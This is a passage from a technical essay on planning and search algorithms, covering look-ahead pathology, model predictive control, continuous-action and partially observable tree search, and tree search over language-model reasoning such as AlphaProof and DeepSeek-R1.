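The search could fail even with an exact model, because it still relied on a learned value function. Replacing Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries all actions regardless of the prior, made scores collapse even with the exact simulator. The value function had learned mostly from positions reached by good moves, and it was unreliable after moves the policy would rarely make. In mazes that a Minipacman program had not seen in training, results fell sharply after 125 simulations with the learned model. They also fell with the exact simulator,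 but only at 3,125 simulations.

### When more search makes play worse

Errors in the evaluator can make deeper search harmful even in very simple games. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, studied a game devised by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of squares, each randomly marked 1 or 0. The first player divides it vertically and discards one half, the second divides the rest horizontally and discards one half, and so on until one square is left. If it is a 1, whoever moved last wins. Nau marked each square 1 with probability 0.382, which keeps the game balanced at any length. His evaluator counted the remaining 1s. This count is a sensible guide and becomes more accurate as the board shrinks.

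Nau calculated the probability of a correct decision for every search depth in games with up to fifteen moves left. With seven moves or fewer, deeper search tended to help. In longer games, *look-ahead pathology* became increasingly common, meaning that deeper search made the decision worse unless it came close to the end of the game.

Searching deeper can increase the error rate. Suppose an evaluator mislabels one position in five at random. If the opponent must choose between two positions that are both won for the player, the search labels the choice correctly only if it labels both positions correctly, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. It is more accurate on lost positions, because it needs to identify only one losing reply. With wins and losses as common as in Pearl's game, the average error rises from 20 per cent to about 22 after one level and 26 after two. To offset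 this, the evaluator must be more accurate on deeper positions, and in Pearl's game its accuracy does not improve fast enough.

In most real games, neighbouring positions are similar. A player who is a queen ahead usually remains ahead after the next few moves, so the evaluator's errors do not combine as they do in a random grid. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises later work by Nau and others, which found the strongest pathology in games with many moves, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluator that distinguishes only a few levels of value. Pathology was not widespread in real games, but it occurred in parts of chess and in variants of the board game kalah. Minimax search shows no pathology on trees in which each move adds a value to a running total. The random trees on which UCT matched alpha-beta were of this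 kind.

Some studies suggest that pathology is more common than researchers once thought. In *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau argue that every game that either player can win should have some sections where deeper search does harm. They modify minimax to recognise these sections and stop searching earlier there. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) reports pathology in more than half of its route-finding problems, which used maps from commercial computer games, so pathology does not require an opponent.

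#### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether UCT has the same problem. In their artificial games, each position is either won or lost for the player to move. Every move from a lost position loses. In a won position, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each other move loses with a fixed probability, called the *critical rate*. At a rate of 1, every position has at most one winning move.

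Suppose the critical rate is 1, each position has two moves, and the first player has to choose between a winning move and a losing one. The table, which follows from the rules of the game, gives the share of positions at each later level that are won for the first player, counting all moves by both sides.

| Further moves | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
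| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% |

The difference halves with each level. A search that explores very evenly has most of its nodes at the deepest level, so the averages for the two moves become almost equal as the tree grows, even if the evaluator judges every position perfectly. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT with $N$ simulations becomes pathological in this way when the exploration constant is at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\ln N)}$. That threshold is about 330 for 100 simulations, whereas UCB1 uses $\sqrt2$, so the proof covers only extreme settings.

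Their experiments are more informative, because pathology appeared at much lower constants. They ran UCT on games 50 moves deep, with 500 games for each setting and between 10 and 100,000 simulations per decision. The evaluator drew its scores from Stockfish's quick evaluations of won and lost chess positions. At a critical rate of 1, UCT's decisions became worse with more search, regardless of the number of moves per position, the exploration constant or the version of the evaluator. At 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and strong exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Alpha-beta search showed similar pathology, particularly at rates of 0.7 and above.

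These results are consistent with the proof that UCT finds the right move given unlimited simulations, because 100,000 simulations cover almost none of the roughly $10^{15}$ final positions in a tree 50 levels deep with two moves per position. They do show that the chance of a correct decision need not rise steadily as the number of simulations grows.

It is less clear how often this pathology matters outside artificial games. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates in chess with deep Stockfish searches and found rates above 0.9 in about 40 to 50 per cent of the positions they sampled. Later in the game, most positions had rates close to 0 or 1. But their model uses one rate for the whole game, while a chess game can move between sharp and quiet positions. UCT also showed few signs of pathology in Pearl's original game. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave the question open for real applications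 and advise users to plot decision quality against the number of simulations before relying on more simulations.

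## Planning with continuous actions, chance and hidden information

Board games suit search programs because a program can list the legal moves, the rules determine what follows from each, and both players see the whole board. A walking robot has none of these advantages, since the torque at each joint can take any value in a range, a foot may slip, and the sensors cover only part of the surroundings. Millidge claims in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* that direct optimisation struggles in such domains, but engineers have long planned on the fly in some of them, mostly without building a tree.

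### Model predictive control

The commonest method is model predictive control. At every step, the program looks for the sequence of actions that maximises the predicted reward over the next $H$ steps plus an estimate of everything after that:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^H\hat V(s_H)\Big].$$

The model predicts the states $s_1,\dots,s_H$, and the evaluator $\hat V$ estimates the value of the last one. The program carries out only $a_0$, observes the new state and solves the problem again from there.

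Replanning corrects errors because each plan starts from where the system is, not from where the model predicted it would be. Suppose a cart at position 0 should move to 10. The model predicts that a push of size $a$ moves the cart by $a$, but the wheels slip and it moves by only $0.8a$. A program that plans once makes one push of size 10 and leaves the cart at 8. A program that replans makes a second push of size 2, which brings the cart to 9.6, and a third of size 0.4, which brings it to 9.92. The model is still wrong, but each push removes four fifths of the remaining distance. Replanning cannot help if the first action does damage that no later action can undo.

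### The cross-entropy method

With continuous actions, the program cannot try every sequence, so it has to sample. In the *cross-entropy method*, it draws candidates from a normal distribution, scores them, keeps the best few, fits a new normal distribution to those, and repeats. For example, with a single action $a$ and the reward $-(a-3)^2$, the first five samples might be 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6.

| Sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
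|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −9 | −4 | −1 | −1 | −9 |

The program keeps the best two samples, 2 and 4. Their mean is 3, so the next samples centre on the best action, which the program has not yet tried. The two kept samples have a standard deviation of 1, compared with 2.15 for all five, so the search also narrows.

The program keeps a separate mean and standard deviation for each number in a sequence of actions. A three-step plan for a simulated dog with 38 joint controls contains 114 numbers, so it needs 114 means and 114 standard deviations. Trying every combination of ten settings per number would mean testing $10^{114}$ sequences.

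However, the method can settle on the wrong answer. If 2 means passing a tree on the left, 3 means driving into it and 4 means passing it on the right, the next samples still centre on 3. Later rounds will probably drift to one side, but not necessarily the better one.

### A learned value in place of a long horizon

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) combines this kind of planning with learned networks. The program learns a value function, a policy and, much like MuZero, a model that predicts rewards and hidden states. To choose an action, it samples action sequences, some of them from the policy, and simulates each with the model. It then moves the sampling distribution towards the sequences with the highest predicted returns, weighting better ones more heavily. After a fixed number of rounds, it carries out the first action of the resulting plan. The next search starts from that plan,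 shifted by one step.

TD-MPC2 uses search to improve only the next three actions and relies on a learned, amortised value function to estimate the return after that. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first three rewards carry 3 per cent of the total weight, so a plan's estimated return depends almost entirely on the value function.

Hansen and colleagues tested the program on 104 simulated control tasks, including walking and handling objects, with the same settings for every task. It learned from less experience than the model-free and model-based programs they compared it with. They also trained single networks on 80 tasks at once, and the average score, on a scale up to 100, rose from 16.0 with 1 million parameters to 70.6 with 317 million. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, though it lists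 robustness and reliability in real use as open problems.

Sampling can fail on long plans even with an exact model. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chain of states with ten actions at each. One action leads forward, the other nine lead to a dead end, and the only reward is at the end of the chain. Among 1,000 random sequences of three actions, the chance that at least one avoids the dead end is 63 per cent. For sequences of ten actions, it is one in ten million. A program with an accurate value function could look one step ahead and pick the right action. The example exaggerates the difficulty for planners like TD-MPC2, whose policy suggests some of the sequences, but Chang and colleagues think it still helps explain why such planners use short horizons.

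### Chance nodes

Model predictive control in the form above can choose badly when outcomes depend on chance, because it compares fixed sequences of actions. For example, suppose a player can take 0.6 at once or wait for a fair coin to land. If she waits, she sees the coin, names the side that is showing and earns 1 if she is right, so waiting is worth 1. But the fixed sequence "wait, then say heads" earns 0.5 on average, and so does "wait, then say tails". A planner that compares these sequences takes the 0.6, however long it searches. Replanning after that doesn't help, because the player has already given up the chance to see the coin.

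Tree search avoids the mistake by placing a *chance node* after each action with an uncertain result. The node has one child for each outcome, and its value is the average of the children's values, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. In the coin game, the best answer is worth 1 after either heads or tails, so waiting is worth $0.5\times1+0.5\times1=1$. An accurate evaluator can have the same effect in model predictive control. If the plan stops just after the coin lands, the value estimate at that point already reflects the player answering correctly.

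Monte Carlo tree search needs little change to handle chance. The selection rule picks the action, and the model then draws the outcome at random. Likely outcomes receive more simulations, so the ordinary mean weights each outcome correctly.

Chance makes the search tree broader. In backgammon, two dice can produce 21 distinct rolls, and a roll typically allows about 20 moves, so a full tree grows by a factor of about 420 per turn. Three turns give about 74 million lines of play, compared with about 8,000 if the players knew the rolls in advance. Alpha-beta pruning also saves less work, because a program can skip outcomes at a chance node only if it knows how good or bad they could be.

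### Trees with infinitely many actions

Because UCB1 tries every action once before it repeats any, a tree with infinitely many actions would stay one level deep. A programmer can replace the range of actions with a fixed grid, but a coarse grid may miss the best action and a fine one makes the tree too broad.

*Progressive widening* adds actions to a node gradually, limiting their number to about $kN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to the node and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $k=1$ and $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the program considers 10 actions after 100 visits and 100 after 10,000, so it can try each action repeatedly and still add new ones. The same limit can apply to continuous outcomes at a chance node.

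Mao, Zhang and colleagues object in *POLY-HOOT* (2020) that progressive widening determines when to add an action but not which one. One common version picks the action at random. If an action is a single number, a random choice has about a one in five chance of being close to the best value, where close means a distance of at most a tenth of the range. If an action consists of 17 numbers, the chance that all of them are that close is about one in 760 billion.

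*Hierarchical optimistic optimisation* (HOO) uses earlier results to decide where to look. It divides the range of actions in two, then keeps dividing the more promising parts. It scores a region at depth $h$ by

$$U=\hat f+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{T}}+\nu\rho^h.$$

Here $\hat f$ is the mean payoff of the actions tried in that region, $T$ is their number and $n$ is the number of tries overall. The first two terms work as in UCB1. The third allows for the region containing a better action than any tried so far. Because $\rho$ is below 1, this allowance shrinks as the regions get smaller. With the reward $-(a-3)^2$ and actions from 0 to 8, HOO would soon concentrate on 0 to 4, then 2 to 4, then the parts closest to 3.

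HOOT runs HOO instead of UCB1 at every node of the search tree. POLY-HOOT changes the exploration bonus to grow as a power of $n$ instead of logarithmically, because payoffs in a tree drift as the deeper choices improve. It also stops dividing the range at a set depth, so that the program keeps returning to actions it has already tried.

The table gives average rewards, where higher is better. The first two columns are from Mao and colleagues. The last two are from *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, 2025), where the tasks had added random noise.

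| Method | Balancing a pole under stronger gravity | Landing a spacecraft | Humanoid robot, 17 controls | Hopping robot, 3 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCT on a fixed grid | 69.4 | −58.0 | −137.0 | 5,217 |
| Progressive widening | 71.5 | −43.1 | −89.7 | 5,219 |
| HOOT | 77.9 | −23.4 | −57.4 | 10,453 |
| POLY-HOOT | 77.9 | −3.0 | −44.4 | 13,231 |

The methods that choose actions by HOO do better on all four tasks, although the landing results vary too much between runs for the differences to be certain. Dam's own method backs up a *power mean*, which lies between the average and the maximum. For two equally visited actions worth 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, the power mean with exponent 2 is 0.58, and with very large exponents it is close to 0.8. His method did about as well as POLY-HOOT on the two robots and clearly better on a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and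 forth to climb a hill.

Speed is a serious obstacle to using these planners on real machines. In the pole-balancing task, HOOT and the full version of POLY-HOOT needed about a second per decision on a laptop, while the standard simulation of that task has fifty time steps per second. The table compares tree searches only with one another, so it does not show that they beat learned policies.

### Hidden states and beliefs

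In many problems, the current state is hidden, so the planner must work with a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state. Suppose the coin has already landed but lies under a cup. The player may take 0.6, name a side, or first pay 0.1 for a peek that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. Once she peeks or names a side, she can no longer take the 0.6.

Her belief in heads starts at 0.5. If she peeks and seems to see heads, it rises to 0.8. For a problem that continues over several steps, the value of an action under belief $b$ is

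$$Q(b,a)=R(b,a)+\sum_z P(z\mid b,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(b',a').$$

$R(b,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, $z$ is an observation, and $b'$ is the belief after observing $z$. Naming a side without peeking is worth 0.5, while peeking once and then answering is worth $0.8-0.1=0.7$. A second peek would reduce this value, so the player should peek once.

The player has to give the same answer in all the states she cannot tell apart. A planner drops this constraint if it guesses the hidden state, solves the game as if the player could see it, and averages the results over many guesses. In each solved game, the player knows the coin's state after peeking and earns $1-0.1=0.9$. The averaged value of a peek would therefore be 0.9 even if the peek revealed nothing, when its true value would be 0.4.

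Planning over beliefs takes more computation than planning over known states for two reasons. First, there are far more beliefs than states. With two states, a belief is a number between 0 and 1, and with a thousand states it consists of 999 such numbers. Second, an exact belief update considers every pair of an old and a new state, as *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) points out, so a thousand states require about a million operations. The planner has to repeat this update for every observation that might follow each action in its tree.

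#### POMCP

Partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, adapts tree search to hidden states without computing exact beliefs. Each node stands for a history of actions and observations, such as "peeked, saw heads". The root also stores a collection of possible current states, called particles.

At the start of each simulation, the program draws one particle and treats it as the true state. It selects actions as UCT does. After each action, a simulator returns the next state, an observation and a reward, and the observation determines which node comes next. The program stores the simulated state in that node as a new particle. Expansion, rollout and backup work as in ordinary tree search.

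In the coin game, about 80 of every 100 simulations that peek and see heads started with the coin showing heads, so "say heads" averages about 0.8 at that node, even though the program never applies Bayes' rule. Simulations that started with heads and those that started with tails share the node and its statistics, so the action chosen there cannot depend on the hidden coin. If the real peek shows heads, that node becomes the new root and its particles become the new belief. If the real observation never came up in the simulations, the program has no particles left and must get new ones another way.

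Silver and Veness used POMCP for Battleship, with about $10^{18}$ states, and for a version of Pac-Man with limited vision and about $10^{56}$ states. Like UCT, POMCP converges in the limit, according to *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021), and *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) describes it as widely adopted. *Artificial Intelligence for Low-Resource Communities* (2019) notes that it works less well when there are many actions, because the tree becomes too broad. Particles represent a large set of states efficiently, but they don't reduce the number of actions the search has to compare.

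### Millidge's claim and recent results

Millidge wrote that Monte Carlo tree search "cannot really be applied" to continuous actions and that no really good planning algorithm for them was known. The first claim was too strong, since HOOT had applied tree search to continuous actions in 2011. He suspected that researchers had not yet found the right algorithm, and he observed that methods combining learning with planning were already closing the gap.

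#### Continuous control

Chang and colleagues tested what planning adds by removing the planner from TD-MPC2 and adding the same planner to MR.Q, a similar program that acts directly from its policy and, like Muesli, learns a model only as a training task. Planning helped TD-MPC2 on nearly all of the simulated control tasks and consistently made MR.Q worse, although the two programs' models were about equally accurate.

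Chang and colleagues traced the problem to the value function. It learns to evaluate the actions that the policy would take, but the planner considers other actions and tends to pick those whose value the function overestimates. They therefore trained several value functions and used the lowest estimate. Planning then helped, and the program outperformed leading methods, both those that plan and those that do not, on a set of more than 50 tasks.

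Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report results that favour amortisation. They compared MR.Q, which acted without planning, to Newt, a planner that extends the approach of TD-MPC2 to hundreds of tasks. When each program trained on 200 tasks together, MR.Q learned faster, scoring 0.11 against Newt's 0.08 after 2 million steps, but both ended at about the same level. On 28 new tasks, after some further training, MR.Q scored 0.62 and Newt 0.55. MR.Q also needed less computing time. Even a simpler program that learned no model matched or beat Newt in the four groups of tasks where the team tried it.

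Most of these runs lasted 10 million steps, whereas earlier tests of Newt used 100 million. The systems compared also differ in more than planning, so the experiment by Chang and colleagues is better evidence about planning. On that evidence, Millidge was right that direct optimisation has difficulty with continuous actions, but part of the difficulty came from the learned value function, not the search.

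#### Hidden information

POMCP does not address a complication in games with an opponent, because its simulator treats other players as part of the environment. In a game with bluffing, the value of a move depends on how often the player makes it. If a player always bluffs with a weak piece, the opponent will soon learn to attack every time. The program therefore has to find good probabilities for its moves, because always picking the move with the highest estimate can make it predictable.

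Earlier search methods for games with hidden information needed more computation as the amount of hidden information grew. They worked for Texas hold'em poker, where a player can hold 1,326 different hands. In the board game Stratego, players hide the identity of their pieces, and there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a Stratego program that learns a policy, a value function and a belief network from self-play. The belief network generates likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces. On each turn, Ataraxos plays out candidate moves under several of these arrangements, estimates their values, and uses the estimates to adjust its policy for that turn only. It then chooses its move from the adjusted policy.

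Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training it cost only a few thousand dollars. Programs built the same way also beat top players at a smaller version of Stratego and set new records in the card games Hanabi and dou dizhu. We cannot tell from the match results alone how much of this strength comes from search.

Search has a larger role in Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro as the first superhuman program for that game. Obscuro searches during play, runs on ordinary consumer hardware and evaluates positions with Stockfish's evaluation function. The paper credits "the power of search alone", which overstates the case, because Stockfish's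 evaluation function draws on much prior work on ordinary chess. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that hidden information makes direct optimisation impractical.

An amortised policy can also succeed without search. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a policy for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information, for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. Hidden information therefore does not rule out search or make it necessary for superhuman play, at least in games that a program can simulate quickly and accurately.

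## Tree search over language-model reasoning

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position, so it already works as a policy. A program can therefore run a tree search over a model's reasoning, treating the text written so far as the state. Compared with Go, the program faces far more possible actions, and it often has no reliable way to tell whether a finished solution is right.

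### What the parts of the search become

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys programs of this kind and distinguishes three ways of defining a node. In many programs, a node is the question plus a partial solution. In others, it is a single step together with the state before it. In a third group, it is a complete solution, and the branches are attempts to rewrite it.

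When nodes are partial solutions, an action is the next step, which may be a sentence, a few lines or a fixed number of tokens. The environment is trivial to model because an action only adds its text to the end of the solution. *DeepSearch* (2025), which uses tree search to train a language model, adds 256 tokens per node and allows 16,384 tokens per solution, so its tree is at most 64 steps deep. In tests of step lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens, longer steps made the tree narrower and the search less likely to find a correct solution.

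A program cannot list all possible steps. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{125}$ strings of 25 tokens, more than the $10^{123}$ possible move sequences in a whole chess game. As with continuous actions, the program samples a few steps from the policy and may sample more later.

The evaluator depends on the task.

| Evaluator | What it judges | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
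| Step scorer, or process reward model | a partial solution | a learned estimate, which can be wrong |
| Test suite | a finished computer program | exact for the tested inputs only |
| Proof checker | each step of a formal proof, and the whole proof | exact for the formal statement |

Some programs ask the language model to score its own partial solutions, and others add several scores together with fixed weights.

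### One simulation on a ticket problem

Adult tickets cost £8 and child tickets £5. Seven people pay £44 in total. How many of them are adults?

Suppose the tree contains two possible first steps, each visited twice. Step A is "Seven child tickets would cost £35", with a prior of 0.6 and a mean score of 0.7. Step B is "The average ticket costs £6.50", with a prior of 0.4 and a mean score of 0.3.

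In selection, the program applies PUCT with $c=1$. A scores $0.7+0.6\times\sqrt4/3=1.10$ and B scores $0.3+0.4\times\sqrt4/3=0.57$, so the program follows A. In expansion, it gives the language model the question and step A, and the model writes a new step: "That is £9 too little, and each adult pays £3 more."

A step scorer then scores the partial solution at 0.9. A program that uses rollouts would instead have the language model finish the solution, then score the result. In backup, A's visits rise to three and its mean to $(0.7+0.7+0.9)/3=0.77$. The root now has five visits, and B's numbers don't change.

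A later simulation may add "9 ÷ 3 = 3, so three are adults". Here a program can check the answer exactly, since $3\times8+4\times5=44$. But if the model had written "That is £9 too little, and each adult pays £8 more", and the scorer had also given this 0.9, the search would have used its next simulations to extend a mistaken step.

### AlphaProof: search with an exact checker

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. A state consists of the goals still to prove and the facts available to prove them. An action is a *tactic*, a short text command that changes the goals. A 3-billion-parameter network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs.

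Each tactic has a reward of −1, so the value of a state is minus the number of tactics left. To use this in PUCT, the program converts it to

$$Q=\gamma^{T-1},$$

where $T$ is the estimated number of tactics left and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, an action that leaves one tactic to go scores 1, and one that leaves five scores 0.66.

Some tactics split a goal into parts that must all be proved, as "A and B" splits into A and B. AlphaProof gives such a node the value of its hardest part. When it chooses which part to work on, it replaces the value $Q$ with $1-Q$, so it tends to try the hardest part first. This saves work because if one part can't be proved, proofs of the others are useless. The calculation is the same as for an opponent's turn in a two-player game, where the node also takes the value of its worst child.

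Like other searches over text, AlphaProof samples its actions, and it samples more at nodes it visits often. Lean rejects tactics that do not work, and AlphaProof merges tactics that lead to the same state. AlphaProof can keep searching one tree, without committing to a tactic, until it finds a proof or exhausts its budget, whereas a Go program must make a move and wait for a reply.

AlphaProof trains in a loop like AlphaZero's, but mathematics has no single starting position. DeepMind therefore used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements. Even a wrong translation was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. Only proofs and disproofs that Lean had verified went into the training data. This stage took about 80,000 TPU days, where a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

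The table gives the percentage of test problems solved at four budgets.

| Average compute per problem | High-school competitions | Past International Mathematical Olympiads, without geometry | Putnam, an undergraduate competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Extra training on the problem, 50 TPU days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
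| Extra training on the problem, 500 TPU days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Compute grows 360-fold from the first row to the second, or about eight and a half doublings, so each doubling added a little over one percentage point on average on the two harder sets. Training made search much more efficient. The final network solved about 30 per cent of the Olympiad problems with 300 simulations, which earlier versions could not do even with far more search.

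For the extra training in the last two rows, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of each hard problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains a copy of its network on them. Learning from many cases is typical of amortised optimisation, but here AlphaProof does it to solve a single problem it has already been given. By Amos's criterion, this training belongs with direct optimisation, because AlphaProof keeps testing attempts against the objective while it works on the answer.

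At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of this extra training. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42. The gold-medal threshold was 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached, according to Google DeepMind (2024).

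Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question. Experts translated the five Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. In a separate test on 50 Olympiad problems, DeepMind's automatic translator got 60 per cent right at the first attempt. Some of the 2024 problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as all numbers with a certain property, so a language model first proposed 500 candidates for each. With ten minutes of search per candidate, AlphaProof disproved 99 and 98 per cent of the wrong ones on two problems, but only 7 per cent on the hardest.

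### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search for R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on a reasoning model, describes an attempt to apply AlphaZero's training loop to text. The team divided answers into smaller parts and searched over them, guided by a previously trained value model. It then trained both the language model and the value model on the answers it found, and repeated the process.

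The report gives two reasons for abandoning this method. First, the space of possible token sequences is exponentially larger than the search space in chess. The team therefore limited how often the search could extend each node. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes in its reconstruction of the project that this limit could leave the search stuck in a local optimum. For example, if the language model writes the one useful next step 5 per cent of the time, four samples will miss it 81 per cent of the time, and twenty will miss it 36 per cent of the time.

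Second, a value model that can judge individual steps is hard to train. Every choice in the search depends on it, so its errors lead to poor training data, which fails to improve it. AlphaGo's value network improved from one round to the next, but the R1 team could not reproduce this with text.

The second reason seems more important. AlphaProof's tactics are also strings of text, so its search space is enormous too, but Lean helps to reduce it by removing invalid steps, and tactics that produce the same state become one node. In free text, "£9 is missing" and "the total is £9 short" are separate nodes unless the program can tell that they mean the same thing. Checking a finished solution against a known answer shows whether its final answer is right, but not which steps contributed to it, and faulty steps can still lead to the right answer.

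The R1 report acknowledges that tree search over text can improve answers when a trained value model guides the search. However, the attempt to improve the model over successive rounds by training it on its own searches failed.

### Tree search and best-of-n sampling

A program can also search without a tree, by generating $n$ complete answers independently and keeping the one that scores best, as in the earlier reward-model example. Researchers call this best-of-$n$ sampling. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that extra samples bring diminishing returns. If each answer has a 20 per cent chance of being right and the scorer is perfect, the chance of success is 59 per cent with four samples, 83 per cent with eight and 97 per cent with sixteen.

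A good step scorer can make tree search far more efficient than independent sampling. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the language model gets each one right half the time. Only one in 1,024 complete attempts is right, so independent sampling needs about 10,240 steps on average to find a solution. A search that recognises each wrong step at once needs an average of two attempts per step, or 20 in all. If the step scores are random, this advantage disappears. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) says tree search can be more efficient when the signal at each step is informative. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends it only with a scorer that is at least 90 per cent accurate.

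*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested one language model and its matching step scorer on 23 sets of mathematical problems. Choosing the solution with the highest final score out of eight gave an average accuracy of 72.7 per cent. Monte Carlo tree search reached 71.2 per cent, and beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial solutions at each step, reached 71.9 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more tokens.

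The scorer was the weak point. At least one of the eight solutions was right 79.8 per cent of the time, but the scorer often failed to pick it out. Its scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but at only 0.37 ten steps earlier. A method that always continued from the highest-scoring partial solution got just 46 per cent right. Monte Carlo tree search avoided much of this problem by backing up only the scores of finished solutions. The results cover one model and one scorer, but other scorers with the same weakness would probably cause similar problems.

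According to the survey by Wei and colleagues, tree search often improves results by 10 to 40 per cent on tasks with reliable checks, such as mathematics and programming, but improves open-ended writing little. The baseline is a single answer in which the model always picks the most probable token, so part of the improvement may come simply from using more compute.

### Fitting the search to a token budget

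An ordinary tree search uses its budget only to decide when to stop, so it may still be opening new branches when too few tokens remain to finish them. In *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026) make the search depend on the fraction of the budget that is left,

$$\rho=1-\frac{C_{\text{used}}}{B},$$

where $B$ is the total number of tokens allowed and $C_{\text{used}}$ the number already written. Their program multiplies the exploration bonus by $\rho$, so after 15,000 of 20,000 tokens the bonus is a quarter of its original size. It also adds a growing bonus for unfinished solutions that are deep in the tree:

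$$(1-\rho)\,\frac{d}{\hat d}.$$

Here $d$ is the depth of the partial solution and $\hat d$ is the typical depth at which answers appear. At $\rho=0.25$, a solution halfway to that depth gains 0.375.

At a node, the program uses scores to choose between following an existing branch and writing a new one. The score for writing a new branch is the mean of the existing branches' scores plus $\rho$ times their variance. The program therefore opens new branches mostly early on, and at nodes where the existing branches have very different scores.

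Miyamoto and colleagues compared this method with others on the hardest level of MATH500, a set of competition problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, a competition for strong American school students. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 30,000 output tokens per problem. "Repeated sampling" is best-of-n with the same scorer, and in "refinement" the model keeps revising one answer.

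| Language model and test | Single answer | Refinement | Repeated sampling | Ordinary tree search | Budget-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 22.4 | 24.1 | 45.0 | 43.0 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.3 | 49.0 | 70.2 | 65.9 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH500 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 76.6 | 79.1 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 3.3 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 10.0 | 8.9 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
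| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 26.7 | 22.8 | 30.6 | 30.0 | 35.0 |

Ordinary tree search beat repeated sampling in only two of the six comparisons. The budget-guided version won four, tied one and lost one. Some of its leads were small. With Qwen3-32B on AIME, its 4.4-point lead amounts to fewer than three of the 60 problems across the two years.

On physics problems, both kinds of tree search beat repeated sampling by larger margins. With Qwen3-32B and 30,000 tokens, ordinary tree search got 35.6 per cent right and repeated sampling got 24.2 per cent. But on these problems the evaluator scored each partial solution by finishing it five times and counting how often the result matched the reference answer. A program working on a new problem has no reference answer, so this result shows how much an accurate evaluator could help but doesn't show how well the search would do without one.

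#### Counting all the compute

The token budget in these experiments covers the text that the language model writes, but not the work of the scorer. Wei and colleagues propose that researchers report generation, scoring, external checks and elapsed time separately. They also suggest combining the first three into a rough total for each question:

$$C\approx 2\,(P_m T_m+P_s T_s)+V.$$

$P$ is the number of parameters in a network and $T$ is the number of tokens it processes. $m$ stands for the language model and $s$ for the scorer. Twice the bracketed expression estimates the number of arithmetic operations the two networks perform. $V$ covers external checks such as running tests.

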